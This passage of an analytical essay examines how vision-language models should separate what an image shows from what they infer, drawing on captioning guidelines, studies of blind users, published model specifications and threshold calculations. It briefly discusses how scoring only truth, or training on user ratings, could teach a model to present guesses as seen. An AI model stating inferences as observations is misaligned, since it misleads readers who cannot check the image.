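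The directive also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Leaving out the sink in (b) would avoid fabrication but withhold a conclusion the reader might need.

### Languages that mark how the speaker knows

English speakers can say that something happened without indicating how they know, but the grammar of some languages makes that hard. The Turkish *geldi* means that somebody came, while *gelmiş* typically adds that the speaker worked this out or heard it from someone else. Tariana, an Amazonian language documented by the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald, has five such markers, which linguists call evidentials. They show whether the speaker saw the event, perceived it through another sense, inferred it from visible traces, assumed it from general knowledge, or heard about it from others.

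A speaker could use these markers to report the half-visible sink in (a) as seen and the sink outside the frame in (b) as assumed. If (b) showed a waste pipe running out of the frame, the speaker could report that sink as inferred instead. In the masking test, the tester makes a similar distinction by covering the thing itself and then, separately, the clues to it.

Such a grammar permits any inference as long as the speaker marks its source. Nobody designed it for accuracy, but it lets listeners know where a claim came from, which a word like "probably" doesn't. Speakers still need such words to show how certain they are, because an assumption, such as that the half-hidden cat has hind legs, can be safer than a claim about something partly seen.

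### What caption writers were told

COCO, the photograph collection behind many tests of object hallucination, also supplied one of the main sets of captions. For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues gathered more than a million captions from online workers. They told workers to describe all the important parts of a scene and to leave out unimportant details, proper names, anything a person might say, and anything that might have happened earlier or might happen later. The instructions did not rule out guesses about the present, such as a person's job or a sink just beyond the frame. When the researchers modelled how often workers agree on a word, they assumed for simplicity that nobody names an object unless it is in the image.

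Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *Collecting Image Description Datasets using Crowdsourcing*, found that workers used their imagination when asked to "describe" a picture and wrote more objective captions when asked to "transcribe" it. But the researchers also rejected captions as "too literal", and told workers that a good caption was one that others would be likely to write. That standard discourages eccentric guesses but not guesses that most people share. It still didn't stop one worker from explaining that a cartoon girl had dropped her hamburger because her sunglasses were too dark for her to see the table.

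Later projects gave conflicting instructions about inference:

- *STAIR Captions* (2017), a Japanese collection, allowed only what the image displays, with no emotions or opinions.
- *Crossmodal-3600* (2022) accepted reasonable assumptions that nothing in the image contradicts, such as calling a mixed group of adults and children "families".
- *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) told workers to write "person" or "child" unless the sex was clear.
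- *JEEM* (2025), which covers four Arabic dialects, asked for background knowledge where necessary, such as where the photograph might have been taken.

Under the *Crossmodal-3600* instructions, "a kitchen with a sink" would be acceptable for (b) but not for (c). Raters were to penalise a false object only when certain that the image didn't imply it. Workers were also to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired friend, who would be less able than a sighted friend to notice that an object had been assumed.

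*ImageInWords* (2024) has stricter and more detailed guidelines. Writers include only what they can deduce from visual cues, and prefer leaving something out to getting it wrong. In one finished description, they mention a white frame but say it is "unclear if the frame is for a mirror or a window". They also omit default features, such as a car's four tyres, and mention a feature when it departs from the norm. Readers can infer the defaults just as well themselves. This works only if the writer has checked for departures, because readers will assume a peacock has two legs unless told otherwise.

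The writers in that project started from a model's draft. In one example, the draft put pink shells in the basket of a toy bicycle, and the writers changed them to flowers. The guidelines warn that people may rely too heavily on such drafts. If they do, a model's guesses could end up in captions that are later used as evidence of what people saw.

### Guesses in human captions

*Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) examines a collection of more than 30,000 photographs with five captions each. In one photograph, a blonde woman and a bald man with crossed arms stand looking at each other. One captioner wrote roughly that, three called the man her boss or manager, and the fifth wrote that the pair were "talking about work". The researchers who created an earlier part of the collection had written that workers given no background information would describe only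 what they could learn from the image alone.

Van Miltenburg calls statements that go beyond the image "unwarranted inferences" and sorts them into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relationship, and job or status. For example, captions describe people in a gym as watching a game, although the picture doesn't show what they are watching. Captions also describe adults near children as parents, and a man in a workshop as a graphics designer.

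Caption writers also reveal their expectations by what they leave out. Among 697 photographs whose captions mention a baby, van Miltenburg counted 504 white babies, 66 Asian ones and 36 black ones. The figures imply that at least one caption mentioned ethnicity for about 1% of the white babies, 5% of the Asian ones and 11% of the black ones. Only 12 photographs had such a caption, but the percentages suggest that writers treated whiteness as a default that did not need mentioning.

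The study doesn't establish how common unwarranted inferences are, because van Miltenburg found the examples by browsing. Follow-up work suggests that they aren't limited to one group of workers. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports them throughout Dutch and German captions too, and workers writing in English, Dutch and German all called the same woman a grandmother. *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020) reports that workers often speculate even when the guidelines tell them not to. It attributes this to the lack of context in the task, since interpreting an unexplained picture often means filling in what is missing.

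A model trained on these captions learns to state guesses as flatly as observations. Collecting more captions per photograph would help to outnumber the guess that someone is a graphics designer, but not the guess that someone is a boss, which three of five writers made. Van Miltenburg doesn't recommend removing all such content, because the captions would then be less typical of how people describe pictures. Van Miltenburg suggests that models learn separate representations for what is visible and for the context people add.

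### Blind readers and wrong captions

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, watched six blind or nearly blind people read 14 tweets whose pictures had automatic captions. Four captions were completely wrong, and the researchers had warned participants that some would be. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged readers to disprove the idea that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed Clinton walking on stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick. One participant decided that the message would make sense if the man on the skateboard was older. The caption for another tweet, about why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people, described a person with a tennis racquet, but the picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David. A participant suggested that the person might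 be a gay tennis player.

These readers used context to make sense of false captions instead of doubting them, even though the captions began with phrases such as "I'm not really confident". The researchers then tested different wordings on 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some captions stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and others the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). When a caption didn't fit its tweet, stressing the chance of error lowered trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale and helpfulness from 3.8 to 3.4 out of five. When the caption fitted, trust didn't change and helpfulness rose slightly.

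The effect is in an encouraging direction, but it is small and not entirely due to emphasis. At the lowest confidence level, the wording changed from "I'm only sort of confident" to "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is", which is a much stronger warning. The analysis also appears to treat each person's ratings of four tweets as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

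Wording that encourages readers to distrust a caption that doesn't fit its context also does little about errors caused by expectation. A skateboarder in a political tweet or an accordion in a kitchen seems suspicious, but a sink in a kitchen doesn't, even when the image contains no sink. Co-occurrence bias produces false reports that fit their surroundings, so they seem plausible to the many readers who judge captions that way.

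### Comparing several descriptions

Many blind people check a description by trying another app. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that automates this. It collected three descriptions from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then merged them and summarised where they disagreed. Fifteen blind and low-vision people looked for unreliable claims about nine difficult images, which meant false claims, opinions, and speculation that nobody could verify from the image.

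| | One description | List of nine | Merged version and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged version as with one description, and a smaller share of their factual objections were mistaken. But nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so this doesn't mean they caught 4.9 times the share of errors. With several descriptions, participants based well over 90% of their flags on inconsistencies between them, so the method can't reveal an error that every model makes. The models that miscounted altered animals and logos gave mostly the same answers when asked again.

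Participants who heard only one description doubted claims for other reasons. Of the 24 claims they flagged, 13 seemed to lack detail and five used tentative language. Both cues can mislead, because an invented licence plate is detailed and an honest inference, such as "probably a sink outside the frame", is tentative. If readers treat every "probably" as a fault, a describer that marks its inferences will seem less reliable than one that doesn't. It is still unclear whether clearly separating observation from inference would avoid this. *CANVAS* (2026), which presents a system that describes artworks, proposes a study of how hedged wording affects blind and low-vision users. It separately suggests trying prompts that tell the model to keep observation apart from interpretation.

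### What users want and how they check

Blind users ask for inference. Participants in the comparison study wanted help with a tornado's likely path and with whether a picture was good enough to post. Users differ on how much risk of error to accept. One participant in MacLeod and colleagues' study preferred less information that was always right, while another wanted more, even if some of it was wrong, and said "I can make that decision whether I want to trust it or not." To make that decision, users need some sign of which parts are doubtful, such as confidence levels or alternative descriptions, but *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) notes that most apps offer little of this. A participant in *Say It My Way* (2026) wanted AI to be "very brutally honest". Another trusted the text an app read from packages because "the app would not invent information".

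Some of the checks people use provide more independent evidence than others. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) scans a can's barcode, then checks whether the model also identifies the contents as beans. The barcode doesn't depend on what cans usually look like, so a match is evidence that the model is right. Another participant takes several photographs, which can correct for glare or a bad angle but not for a model's fixed bias toward the typical answer. A second app helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. For money, documents and medicines, people in these studies often ask a sighted person.

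For a blind user who is alone, asking follow-up questions is the closest thing to cross-examining the model. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) reports a diary study in which people trusted GPT-4o's descriptions more than those of an older captioning model, but GPT-4o struggled in back-and-forth conversation. Even a fluent reply may add little, because the same model can support one invented detail with another.

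Interviewees in *More Than Just Access* (2026) were sceptical of AI descriptions because they generally couldn't verify them. One caught a wrong measurement because they knew the subject; the system had given no warning. According to the study, the descriptions are least trustworthy when people have no other way to check, which is often why they asked for a description.

### How the reader's position changes the report

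Radiologists, witnesses, analysts and speakers of Tariana can all report conclusions, and their listeners can learn what kind of evidence each conclusion rests on. How much of that evidence the report must include depends on what else the reader can consult. A doctor can open the scan, and a lawyer can question the witness. A sighted person who reads "a kitchen with a sink" under photograph (b) can look at the picture and see that the frame ends too soon to confirm the caption. This reader may need only a glance to catch an unmarked guess.

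A blind person alone in the kitchen needs the caption to supply what a glance would have shown. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), which studies descriptions for blind makers of 3D models, cites a proposal that AI systems should strategically reveal their limits so that users can adjust how much they rely on them. The word "probably" signals uncertainty but doesn't explain its cause. If the caption adds that the relevant spot is outside the frame, the user knows to turn the camera. If the spot is behind someone, the user can ask them to move, and if the picture is blurred, a steadier photograph may resolve the uncertainty.

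## A rule for what a model should say

Radiologists and intelligence analysts follow rules written for their professions. The nearest equivalent for a vision-language model is the document that describes how its developer wants it to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one and ask their models to be honest and to express uncertainty, but their guidance on these subjects is mostly about text.

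### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) says models should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. This matters more when the doubt is greater or a wrong answer would do more harm. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Models should normally use phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages, and round any number they are unsure of.

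Two of OpenAI's examples involve pictures. In the first, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should reply that it can't make out the label and ask for the name of the medicine. OpenAI rejects both "I can't answer that" and a reply that the pill "looks like ibuprofen". In the second, a user holds a page up to the camera, but glare hides the text. The model should mention the glare and ask the user to adjust the page or read it aloud.

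The ibuprofen answer is already hedged, so a hedge evidently doesn't excuse a guess about a label that nobody can read. But neither example covers the sink outside the frame in photograph (b), where the guess is good and the only fault would be presenting it as something visible in the photograph. OpenAI's ban on lying doesn't clearly cover the sink either, because it concerns "intentionally untrue statements" and deliberate omissions. "There is a sink" is probably true of the kitchen in (b), and a model can write it without intending to mislead. That leaves the advice on uncertainty, which has the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority.

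OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first change could apply when a user asks "What colour is the sink?" about an image with no sink, and the second could apply when an image never arrived.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, states that Claude models should sincerely assert only what they believe, and convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. They should also never try to create a false impression, even through technically true statements or misleading implication. The rule against false impressions comes closest to covering (b), since "a kitchen with a sink" may be true and still imply that the photograph shows a sink. But this rule, too, is about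 what the model is trying to do.

Anthropic also asks Claude to use good judgement about "conversational inputs", such as documents and search results, and to trust a well-established programming tool more than an unreliable website. Photographs presumably count too, but that guidance is about whether an input is reliable, and a model can misreport a reliable photograph.

Outsiders have few ways to check how well OpenAI's models follow the two picture examples. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released 596 prompts that test compliance with the Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%, but the prompts are all text-only. For now, OpenAI tests behaviour with images internally.

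### Comparing three outputs

A model can state a claim as seen, state it as inferred, or leave it out. To compare these options by their value to the reader, suppose that a correct claim scores 1 and an omitted claim scores 0. A wrong claim scores −10 if the model states it as seen and −2 if the model marks it as an inference. Marking subtracts a further 0.3 whether or not the claim is true, because it lengthens the sentence and leaves the reader less sure.

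| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| State as seen | 1 | −10 |
| State as inferred | 0.7 | −2.3 |
| Do not mention | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but they put the outcomes in the same order as OpenAI's ranking. If the claim has a probability p of being true, the average values are:

state as seen: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

state as inferred: 0.7p − 2.3(1 − p) = 3p − 2.3

Marking therefore beats silence when p is above about 77%, and stating the claim as seen beats marking it when p is above about 96%. For the claim "there is a sink", the three photographs give:

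| Photograph | Probability of a sink | State as seen | State as inferred | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Half of the sink is visible | 92% | 0.15 | 0.47 | Inferred |
| (b) The place is outside the frame | 80% | −1.20 | 0.10 | Inferred |
| (c) Unbroken worktop | 2% | −9.78 | −2.24 | Do not mention |

The model should mark even the half-visible sink in (a), because the example assumes a poor view that favours a sink by only 3 to 1. If the view favoured a sink by more than about 6.4 to 1, the probability of a sink would exceed 96%. In (b), marking the sink is only slightly better than not mentioning it. If most readers would assume a sink anyway, so that a correct mention is worth less than about 0.88 to them, the model should leave it out.

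In (c) the model should not report a sink, but it can report that there isn't one. That claim is 98% likely to be true, so stating it as seen is worth 0.78, compared with 0.64 for marking it.

### How the stakes change the thresholds

Let A be the cost of a wrong claim stated as seen, B the cost of a wrong claim marked as inferred, and k the cost of marking. Silence can also be harmful, so let D be the cost of leaving out something true. Then:

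mark instead of staying silent if p > (B + k) / (1 + B + D)

state as seen instead of marking if 1 − p < k / (A − B)

The table applies these formulas to some other invented costs, with k at 0.3 throughout.

| Claim | A | B | D | Mark above | State as seen above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 2 | 0 | 77% | 96% |
| An object in a casual caption | 2 | 1 | 0 | 65% | 70% |
| A tumour on a scan | 100 | 5 | 20 | 20% | 99.7% |
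| "A car is coming", for a blind user at a road | 2 | 1 | 100 | 1.3% | 70% |
| "The road is clear", for the same user | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | Never | 99.9% |

In a casual caption, the model has little reason to mark anything as inferred, because errors do little harm. On the scan, it should mention a possible tumour even when there probably isn't one, since another test can rule it out. If leaving out a real tumour did no harm, the model would stay silent until it was 88% sure. OpenAI ranks "no answer" above a hedged wrong answer, which is sensible for a trivia question but could be dangerous on a scan.

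For the blind user, the model needs a higher threshold for calling the road clear than for warning of a car. A false warning delays the user by a few seconds, so even a small chance of a car is worth mentioning. But someone who hears "it's probably clear" may step out and be hit if the model is wrong, so marking that claim as uncertain is never the best option. If the model is less than 99.9% sure, it should not call the road clear. It should instead explain what it can't see, such as the lane behind a parked van, because the user might take silence as a sign that the road is safe.

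### Why confidence is not enough

With the thresholds for a casual caption, the model would report the sink in (b) as seen, since 80% is above 70%. Raising the threshold to 96% would prevent this, but stronger context can still produce a probability above it. If 99 in 100 kitchens have a sink in that place, the model can be 99% sure of a sink outside the frame. It can be 99.8% sure of the hind legs of a cat half hidden by a fence. A model that mistakenly counts the original kitchen prior three times also passes the threshold, because its odds become 64 to 1, or about 98%.

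So the rule needs a second condition. To state something as seen, the model must have enough image support for it, which the masking test can measure. A natural minimum is the support needed for the pixels alone to raise an observer's confidence from even odds to the threshold. With a threshold of 96%, that requires a likelihood ratio of about 26. The poor view in (a), with a ratio of 3, falls short, while a sharp view of the basin, with a ratio of 1,000, passes. For a casual caption, the minimum is only 2.3, so the model could report the sink as seen in (a) but not in (b), where the ratio is 1.

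Stating an inference as something seen would mislead an insurer who files the caption as a record of what the photograph proves. It doesn't matter to a reader who just wants to know whether the kitchen has a sink, because a claim that is 99% certain is equally useful to them whether it was seen or inferred. Let f be the harm to the reader from a true claim with a false account of its source. When the claim is almost certain, stating it as seen is worth 1 − f and marking it as inferred is worth 0.7, so marking is better whenever f exceeds 0.3. A model rarely has information about how people will use its caption, so it seems reasonable to assume that f is usually above 0.3.

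The third condition is that the user's question sets how much inference the answer should contain. Someone who asks for a list of visible objects doesn't need to hear about the sink in (b), even as a marked guess. But "Do you think there's a sink in this kitchen?" asks for an inference, so marking the answer as one adds no burden for the reader and k is 0. The threshold for marking then falls from 77% to 67%, and stating the sink as seen has no advantage at any probability below 100%. Askell and Carlsmith similarly want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally".

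The whole rule is then:

1. State a claim as seen if its probability is above the higher threshold and the image support is strong enough.
2. Otherwise, state it as inferred if its probability is above the lower threshold and the user would want the inference. Mention what it rests on.
3. Otherwise leave it out. If the user asked about it, explain why the picture doesn't settle the question.

### Three difficult requests

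**A vivid description.** A user sends photograph (b) and asks for a vivid description. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which speaker and listener both know are not direct statements of the speaker's views. OpenAI allows a model to invent government statistics for a satirical article, because the user doesn't expect them to be true. A story set in the kitchen could therefore include a sink full of dishes. But a user who asks for a vivid description of a photograph wants lively wording and still expects the objects to be real. If sunlight glares off the tiles, the model can say so, and it can add that somebody has probably been washing up just out of view. Detailed descriptions tend to contain more invented objects than direct answers do, so the model should be especially careful here.

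Suppose a user sends the picture of the three-legged peacock and asks how many legs it has. The model can say it sees three, because a clear view of three legs is strong enough evidence to outweigh the rarity of such birds. If it instead answered "two" from its knowledge of birds, it couldn't present that as a count, even if it were almost certain, because the answer would be the same with the legs covered. If tall grass hid part of the bird, the model should report the legs it can see and add that another may be hidden.

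OpenAI's advice to round uncertain numbers helps when the image shows a crowd, where "about a hundred people" is better than an exact 98. If the image shows no crowd, any number is a fabrication, and rounding only makes it vaguer.

**A missing image.** If no image has arrived, every claim has an image support of 1, and the model can't state anything as seen. It should first report that the image is missing. It should not guess a number plate, because any particular plate is very unlikely. An inference can still be useful. If a doctor asks about an X-ray that failed to upload, and 30% of such patients have pneumonia, that is above the 20% threshold for the scan, so the model would be justified in mentioning pneumonia. It must make clear that this comes from what is known about such patients and not from an X-ray.

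### Scoring that rewards abstention

A model trained to get the most answers right will learn to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I can't tell" earn 0, then even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. The remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when:

p > c / (1 + c)

To set a threshold of t, a developer should deduct t / (1 − t) points for each error. A penalty of 3 points gives a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 10 points gives 91%.

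The values for the three outputs can serve as a score in the same way. A model that knows its chance of being right will score highest by following the two thresholds. But this score depends only on whether the claim is true. If 99% of kitchens have a sink, reporting a sink outside the frame as seen would score 0.89 on average, compared with 0.67 for marking it as inferred. Training on this score would teach the model to fabricate.

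To prevent this, developers need to label each claim separately. The answer "A kettle stands on the worktop, and the sink is probably to the left" contains two claims. For each one, a labeller would record whether it is true, whether the picture shows it, and whether the answer presents it as seen or inferred. The developer can then withhold full credit from a true claim that the model wrongly presents as seen, and still reward the same claim when the model marks it as inferred. Earlier training methods that treated every undetected object as an error could not make this distinction.

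Labelling claims is slow, and people don't always agree about what is visible, as the study of facial cues showed. Edited images reduce the work, because the editor already knows what changed. The three kitchen photographs could themselves form a training set:

| Version | What the answer should contain |
|---|---|
| The sink is in clear view | A sink, stated as seen |
| The same photograph, cropped before the sink | A sink, marked as inferred, or no mention |
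| The same photograph, with worktop painted over the sink | No sink |

A model can't do well on all three by always reporting sinks, never reporting them, or making every claim tentative. Developers would also have to include unedited photographs of bare worktop, or the model might learn to recognise the traces of editing instead of the missing sink.

Blank images provide the easiest check because they need no labels. The tester sends a question with a black picture or no picture, and any detail the model claims to see is a fabrication. This check can't show whether the model ignores real images, so testers should also replace the correct image with another of the same kind, such as a different patient's scan.

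Finally, testers can group a model's claims by how it presented them and count how many in each group are true. With the original values, most claims about visible things that the model marked as uncertain should be 77% to 96% likely to be true. If 99% of them are true, the model is hedging too much, and if only 60% are, it is mentioning too many doubtful things. Testers also need to count the visible objects the model leaves out.

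### Recent results on calibration and abstention

The rule depends on calibration, meaning that claims to which a model assigns 80% confidence should be true about 80% of the time. On Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, the two models that stated their confidence averaged 91% but were right only 18% of the time. Under the original thresholds, such a model would mark a typical answer as inferred. Its expected score would be 0.43, but its actual average would be −1.76. Stating the answers as seen would average about −8. Marking them as inferred limits the damage from misplaced confidence but doesn't make them worth giving. These pictures were designed to defy expectations, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is probably much smaller on ordinary photographs.

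*What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested both accuracy and caution. Its benchmark, CoSimUE, has 1,012 images. In the first part, each question comes with an original photograph and an edited one that reverses the right answer, and a model succeeds only if it answers correctly for both images. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

The second part has 100 questions that can't be answered from the picture, such as what a car's owner is called, whether two people are sisters, or whether a shirt is pure cotton. Six language models rated how uncertain each answer sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers added up the average ratings.

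| Model | Both pictures right | Same answer to both | Uncertainty score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 85.4% | 13.9% | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 77.7% | 20.5% | 44.9 |
| Grok 4 | 73.4% | 24.4% | 58.6 |
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 25.6% | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 31.5% | 54.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 36.9% | 70.0 |
| MiniGPT4 | 26.4% | 57.6% | 45.2 |

When the leading models failed on a pair, they nearly always gave the same answer to both pictures. This accounts for about 94% of GPT-5's failures, compared with two thirds for random guessing. In these cases the answer didn't change with the part of the picture that should have decided it, so that answer would fail the second condition even when it happened to be right.

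Accuracy and caution didn't go together. GLM-4.5 was the most accurate model but only moderately cautious, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least accurate of the six leading models and the most cautious. Their developers have since released newer models.

The uncertainty score is a poor measure of whether a model can identify what an image doesn't show. It measures wording, so a model that answered "perhaps" to everything would do very well. The researchers didn't check for needless hedging on the questions that had answers. MiniGPT4 scored higher than GPT-5, although it did little better than chance on the paired pictures. The judges' instructions also define a definite statement as one that gives clear and conclusive information, so a judge might mark down the firm reply "The photograph doesn't show who owns the car", even though the rule requires that reply. The six judges were the same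 six leading models that appear in the table, although they agreed closely with one another.

Other results suggest that training affects caution more than size does. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 scored only 3.4 points higher on uncertainty than the 7-billion-parameter version. The score rose much more between the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, from 11.8 to 56.7. He and colleagues attribute this rise to the combination of sharper images and better training data. The training data seems the more likely cause, because sharper images alone slightly lowered the score in two older models. But the comparison can't establish this, since the two versions differ in several ways.

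Training a model to abstain can also go too far, as when Ahmed and colleagues' training made Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuse more questions about valid images.

### Whether constant hedging makes reports useless

A description that said every object was "probably" there would be tiresome, and developers are trying to avoid such hedging. OpenAI reports that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to help in a "hedge-everything" way, and they consider deliberately vague answers dishonest.

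The rule discourages this kind of hedging. Suppose a sharp photograph supports 20 claims, each 99.9% certain. Marking them all would add a penalty of 20 × 0.3 = 6. It would reduce the penalty for an error by 8, but with 0.02 errors expected, the average reduction is 0.16, so the model should state all 20 as seen. Most of what a clear photograph shows is this certain, and only the few doubtful or unseen things need a mark.

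A more serious worry is that readers dislike having inferences marked. In the study that compared several descriptions, some blind participants treated tentative wording as a sign that a claim was unreliable. If users prefer descriptions that sound certain, a company that trains its models on users' ratings may teach the models to stop marking inferences.

Stating the source of a claim may help more than expressing general doubt. "The sink must be to the left, outside the frame" sounds competent and makes clear that the sink isn't in the image. A model can also collect its inferences in one place, as radiologists do. If one sentence covers five inferences, the penalty for marking each falls from 0.3 to 0.06. The threshold for including an inference then drops from 77% to 69%, and the threshold for stating a claim as seen rises from 96% to 99%. Grouping inferences therefore lets the model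 include more of them while stating fewer claims as seen. Nobody has yet shown that readers respond this way, however.

### Whether a model can report the source of its claims

The rule requires a model to separate what it saw from what it inferred, but there is good reason to doubt that it can. When researchers artificially activated a concept inside a model, the model often reported the concept as a visible object. A model trained to write "I can see" and "probably" might learn only which objects people tend to hedge about. It would then mark a sink as inferred because sinks are often out of frame, regardless of whether the photograph showed one.

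This is a strong objection to relying on a model's own account of where a claim came from. But a developer can have software check the source with the masking test, which doesn't require the model to have any insight into its own workings. If covering the part of the image where the sink should be barely changes the probability of the claim, the software can replace "there is" with "there is probably" before the user reads the answer.

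The check has practical limits. A description with 20 claims would need at least 20 extra runs, which may be justified for a medical scan but not for a holiday photograph. The software also has to find the right area to cover, and models have had trouble locating the evidence for an inference. The second run can also be wrong. If the model gives the image too little weight, a well-supported claim will look like a guess, though this error leads to an unnecessary "probably" rather than a fabrication.

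Reading the source from the model's internal activity would be quicker. Existing mirage classifiers aren't accurate enough to determine on their own whether a model should write "I can see", but they could help choose which claims to put through the slower check.

Training on sets of edited pictures might also make a model's wording reliable. To learn to say "I can see a sink" when one is in view, "there is probably a sink" when the frame ends too soon to show one, and nothing about a sink when the worktop is bare, a model has to base its wording on the pixels. It could do this without being able to explain how, just as speakers of Tariana can choose the right ending without a theory of evidence. Testing the model on new kinds of objects and scenes would show whether the training has worked. If its choice between "I can see" and "probably" still follows the edits there, its wording is good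 evidence of where its claims come from.

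## Should a model have humanlike priors?

A model that follows the rule for reporting still needs probabilities, which depend partly on what it expects. In the kitchen examples, the expectation was the share of kitchens that have a sink. Developers could instead try to make a model expect what a person would. Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, asks whether AI should hallucinate "more like the human brain" rather than not at all. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, proposes building AI perception from separate parts modelled on regions of the brain.

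"Humanlike priors" could mean several things. A model might share people's expectations, which set the prior odds. It might give the evidence in an image the same weight w that people give it, where w = 1 is full weight. Or it might make the same errors as people, whatever causes them.

A model can share one of these with people without sharing the others. Models and people both expect a bird to have two legs, but when shown a picture edited to give a bird three, people nearly always count three, while models often say two. Different expectations can also lead to the same error. In photograph (c), a viewer with prior odds of 4 to 1 for a sink who gives the bare worktop 13% of its proper weight ends up at about 2 to 1. So does a viewer with prior odds of 99 to 1 who gives it 74%.

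### The argument for humanlike priors

The argument has three premises:

1. Human expectations fit the everyday world.
2. Models work in that world.
3. People can more easily anticipate errors that they might make themselves.

Good evidence supports the first premise, at least in familiar places. In *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) asked people to list the objects they would expect in a kitchen, an office and three other kinds of scene. They scored these lists as if they were memories of particular photographs, though the people had never seen the photographs. The first object on the list was in the photograph 85% of the time. After 16 guesses, more than 55% of the objects named were still correct. Other people who had studied the photographs for two or ten seconds were right about 90% of the time, and they could stop whenever they were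 unsure.

In a study by Steyvers and Hemmer that used mostly unaltered photographs, 9% of people's recollections of strongly expected objects were wrong, compared with 18% for objects that people hardly expected. An experiment by Brewer and Treyens (1981) seems to suggest the opposite. After people spent a short time in an academic's office that contained no books, 30% of them later recalled seeing books. Steyvers and Hemmer object that offices without books are rare.

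The two results are compatible. Suppose that 5% of offices have no books, that 30% of visitors to those offices falsely recall some, and that 60% of visitors to the other offices correctly recall them. Among 1,000 visitors, 15 recall books falsely and 570 correctly, so only 2.6% of these memories are wrong. If half of the offices had no books, the figure would be 33%, even though people's memories would work the same way. Similarly, one dining table in Steyvers and Hemmer's photographs had no tablecloth, and 19% of people recalled one anyway. So expectations make memory accurate because most offices and dining tables are typical, even though people are poor at noticing when one isn't.

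Humanlike priors suit medical scans less well, because most people have no useful expectations about a lung scan. The prior would have to be a radiologist's. Human expectations also mislead on images deliberately edited to contradict them. Even accurate expectations can make a real case of something rare seem unlikely. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a doctor is right to doubt a faint sign of it. When missing the disease could cause serious harm, a model should lower the probability at which it mentions the disease, without overstating how common it is.

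The second premise is true of holiday photographs but not of all the images people give to models, which include scans, photographs of half-built kitchens and pictures altered to deceive. Scale also matters, because a system that processes more images will receive more rare ones. A person who looks at a thousand scenes a day would see a one-in-a-million scene about once every three years, while a system that processes ten million pictures a day would receive about ten daily.

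The third premise conflates predicting a type of error with noticing one in a particular caption. Developers who know that people remember seeing books in offices that had none can test a model on such offices. But someone reading a single caption is least likely to question an error that fits their own expectations. Humanlike errors may therefore be easier for developers to predict but harder for readers to notice.

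### What human expectations cost

Human memory can also supply the sink outside the frame in photograph (b). In *Wide-angle memories of close-up scenes* (1989), Intraub and Richardson had people study close-up photographs and later draw them from memory. The drawings usually included a strip of background that the photographs hadn't shown. Psychologists call this boundary extension, and for decades many regarded it as a general feature of memory for scenes. In *Boundaries Extend and Contract in Scene Memory Depending on Image Properties* (2020), Bainbridge and Baker tested a much larger and more varied set of pictures and found that memory cropped the view about as often as it widened it. People tended to widen close-ups of objects and crop broad views. One later proposal is that remembered pictures drift towards the distance from which people usually view such a scene, which would mean that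 both kinds of error come from expectation.

Experiments on the blind spot test more directly how far people trust what they have filled in. In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) showed people two striped discs, one on the left and one on the right, and used 3D glasses to control which eye saw each disc. Some discs had a small patch in the middle where the stripes ran the other way. People had to choose the disc without a patch. When the middle of a disc fell in the blind spot, the brain filled it with continuous stripes whether or not there was a patch.

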